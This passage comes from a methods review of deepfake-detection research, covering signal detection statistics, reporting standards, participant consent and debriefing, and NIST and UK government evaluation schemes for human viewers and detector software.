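Psychologists can estimate d′ and c while allowing for differences between people and between clips. Let P be the probability that a person says "fake", and let x be +½ for a fake clip and −½ for a real one. The signal detection formulas can then be combined into one equation:

z(P) = −c + d′ × x

A mixed-effects model adds terms for the individual person and clip:

z(P) = −(c + person's caution + clip's plausibility) + (d′ + person's skill) × x

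The added terms are random effects, which means the model treats each set of them as draws from a bell curve centered on zero and estimates the curve's width. Further terms measure how much each condition changes c and d′. The model should also let a condition's effect vary between clips, since compression may hide the flaws in one fake but not those in another.

Josephs and colleagues used t-tests to compare people's individual scores. These tests account for differences between participants but not for the choice of clips, so a result could be specific to those clips. The mixed-effects model supports conclusions about similar clips that weren't in the study, if the researchers sampled the study's clips fairly.

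When each person sees only one fake, researchers can't estimate each person's skill. They have to drop the term for individual skill from the model and should report the skill of the group as a whole.

Excluding inattentive participants and slow answers is normal practice and protects against random clicking, but in a study of distracted viewers it also removes some of the distraction. Josephs and colleagues, for example, removed anyone who failed three or more of five attention checks and dropped answers that took over a minute. Researchers could exclude people only for technical faults in the main analysis, then show whether stricter rules change the result. They should register the exclusion rules, the main outcomes and the meaning of "add up" before collecting data.

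### What every study should report

Readers can't judge how widely a result applies unless they know what share of the clips was fake and how large the picture was. The following list is a proposed minimum set of details to report.

| Topic | What to report |
|---|---|
| Target | Population, device, setting and decision |
| Fakes | Generators and their release dates, number of clips, method of selection and number discarded |
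| Real clips | Source, evidence that they are genuine and how they match the fakes |
| Files | Resolution, codec, quality setting and number of encodings |
| Viewing | Device, picture width, sound, time limit and median viewing time |
| Expectations | Share of fakes, any warning and any feedback |
| Viewer's state | Second task, time of day, sleepiness, breaks and position in the session |
| Human judgments | Counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct acceptances in each arm, with d′ and c |
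| Unprompted reactions | Share who noticed something and share who reported it, with and without a fake |
| Belief | Ratings after the fake, the real partner and the text |
| Detectors | Version, date, source of the threshold, both error rates, AUC and hit rate at 1% false alarms |
| Losses | Dropouts and exclusions in each arm |

Raw counts are especially useful because other researchers can calculate d′, c or accuracy from them and can spot printing errors.

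### Consent, debriefing and harm

Participants can't know about the fake before they scroll through the feed, because knowing would change how they watch. Researchers usually describe the study truthfully but incompletely, with approval from an ethics board, and explain the rest at the end. Participants should then be able to withdraw their data.

Lewis and colleagues obtained consent and afterwards told everyone who had seen the deepfake which video was fake. Telling them may not be enough if the fake makes a harmful claim. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, about half of the people who accepted that a confession was fake still relied on it. Debriefing should therefore also correct the claim, and researchers should run a short survey a week later to check whether the false belief persists.

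The researchers should send an explanation to everyone who started the study, because someone who closes the feed just after seeing the fake never reaches the debriefing page.

A fake can also harm the person it shows, and a participant can copy it by recording the screen. The safest choice is to use actors who have agreed to the exact words and actions in the clip. Another option is to use synthetic faces that don't belong to real people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does this in its 2026 deepfake project, according to its *GenAI* page.

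Both choices give up some realism, because viewers may judge familiar people differently. Researchers should limit fakes of public figures to harmless claims, such as a preference for tea over coffee, and shouldn't create sexual fakes of real people. In the UK, a law that took effect in February 2026 makes it illegal to create intimate deepfakes of adults without their consent.

*Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) explains how researchers can alter feeds on open networks such as Bluesky without the company's cooperation. But a new deepfake in such a feed could spread to people who never agreed to take part. It would be safer to study how users respond to fakes that are already circulating, or to labels on them.

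Ethics boards may also need newer guidance. In *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments*, Straub, Burton and colleagues argue that researchers should ask the public what it finds acceptable and use the answers to update the rules.

### Official evaluation schemes

Official schemes have concentrated on software. The most detailed rules come from NIST's *GenAI Image Discriminators Evalplan* (2025), the plan for a pilot test of image detectors. Teams had to finish training before running the test, and they couldn't look at the test images or use them for tuning. They also had to put their chosen threshold in the name of their submission file, so they couldn't adjust it after seeing the results.

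The plan includes the AUC and the hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate of 10%. When fakes are rare, almost all alarms at that rate would be wrong, so a limit of 1% or lower would be more useful to a platform.

NIST also planned to report Brier scores, which penalise confident mistakes. For a fake, the score is (p − 1)², where p is the detector's estimate of the chance that the image is fake. For a real image, it is p². A detector that gives a fake a 40% chance scores 0.36 on it, while one that gives it 2% scores 0.96. Confident mistakes matter when people see the estimates, since confident wrong advice misled viewers in the experiment with the Kim and Putin deepfakes. The example study should therefore include Brier scores for any detector that reports probabilities.

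NIST asks for a description of the top systems' models, hardware and training data. This is close to a reporting standard for detectors, but there is no equivalent for human viewers.

NIST's newer programme, *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* (updated in August 2026), focuses more on degraded files. It outlines planned guidelines for forensic examiners who want to test their own tools. The guidelines call for testing on files such as low-quality surveillance footage and recompressed social media clips, using fakes from both older and newer generators, and retesting after every software update. A practice kit will include sample files and scoring software.

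The planned guidelines rely on ROC curves and the AUC, but an examiner deciding about one recording would also need to know how often the tool is wrong at the threshold it uses. NIST plans to collect information on how examiners work, which could help researchers design a test of examiners and tools together.

In the UK, the Home Office and its partners are developing a framework for testing detectors against fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse. According to *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, published in February 2026, the government will use the framework to set expectations for industry. Microsoft hosted a related four-day challenge in which more than 350 participants had to identify real, fake and partly altered media under pressure.

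That challenge came closer to working conditions than a benchmark does, at least for specialists. But neither this announcement nor the later case study, *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, gives the share of fakes, the error rates or the rules for setting thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how realistic the tests were or how well the tools performed.

Kimery (2026) reports in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* that the US Department of Homeland Security is extending its tests of remote identity checks to deepfakes and AI-generated documents. Realistic conditions should be easier to define for identity checks than for a video feed, because identity checks are a narrower target.

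### Can one protocol represent every viewer?

The example study would reveal little about teenagers in another country or about fact-checkers at work, but a protocol can fix the procedure and let researchers choose the settings. A group studying fact-checkers would use large monitors, let them search for a clip's source and raise the share of fakes. It could keep the clean control arm, the reporting table and a small set of clips common to all studies. If two groups of viewers scored differently on the common clips under the same clean conditions, the fakes could not explain the difference.

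Results from separate arms can also be combined to estimate hit rates for different audiences. If a two-second look lowers the hit rate by 8 points and 60% of views are that short, the average loss is 4.8 points. Such estimates are reliable only if the losses from different conditions are additive, so testing at least two conditions in combination is worth the extra effort.

*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) notes that participants using a simulated feed may see an unfamiliar interface, posts they wouldn't normally see and few realistic social signals. Experiments on real platforms avoid these problems, but Condom-Tibau and colleagues point out that users there influence one another, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of a change. They rate types of experiment on nine properties, including realism, control and isolation, and describe a trade-off between control and realism. A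 deepfake study could therefore repeat its most important comparison on an open platform, using posts that are already there.

Experiments can't test every situation. Researchers can't ethically make parents believe that a kidnapper has their child, so they can't measure how well frightened parents recognise a cloned voice. For such cases, the evidence has to come from victims' accounts, recordings of real calls and banks' records of who paid.
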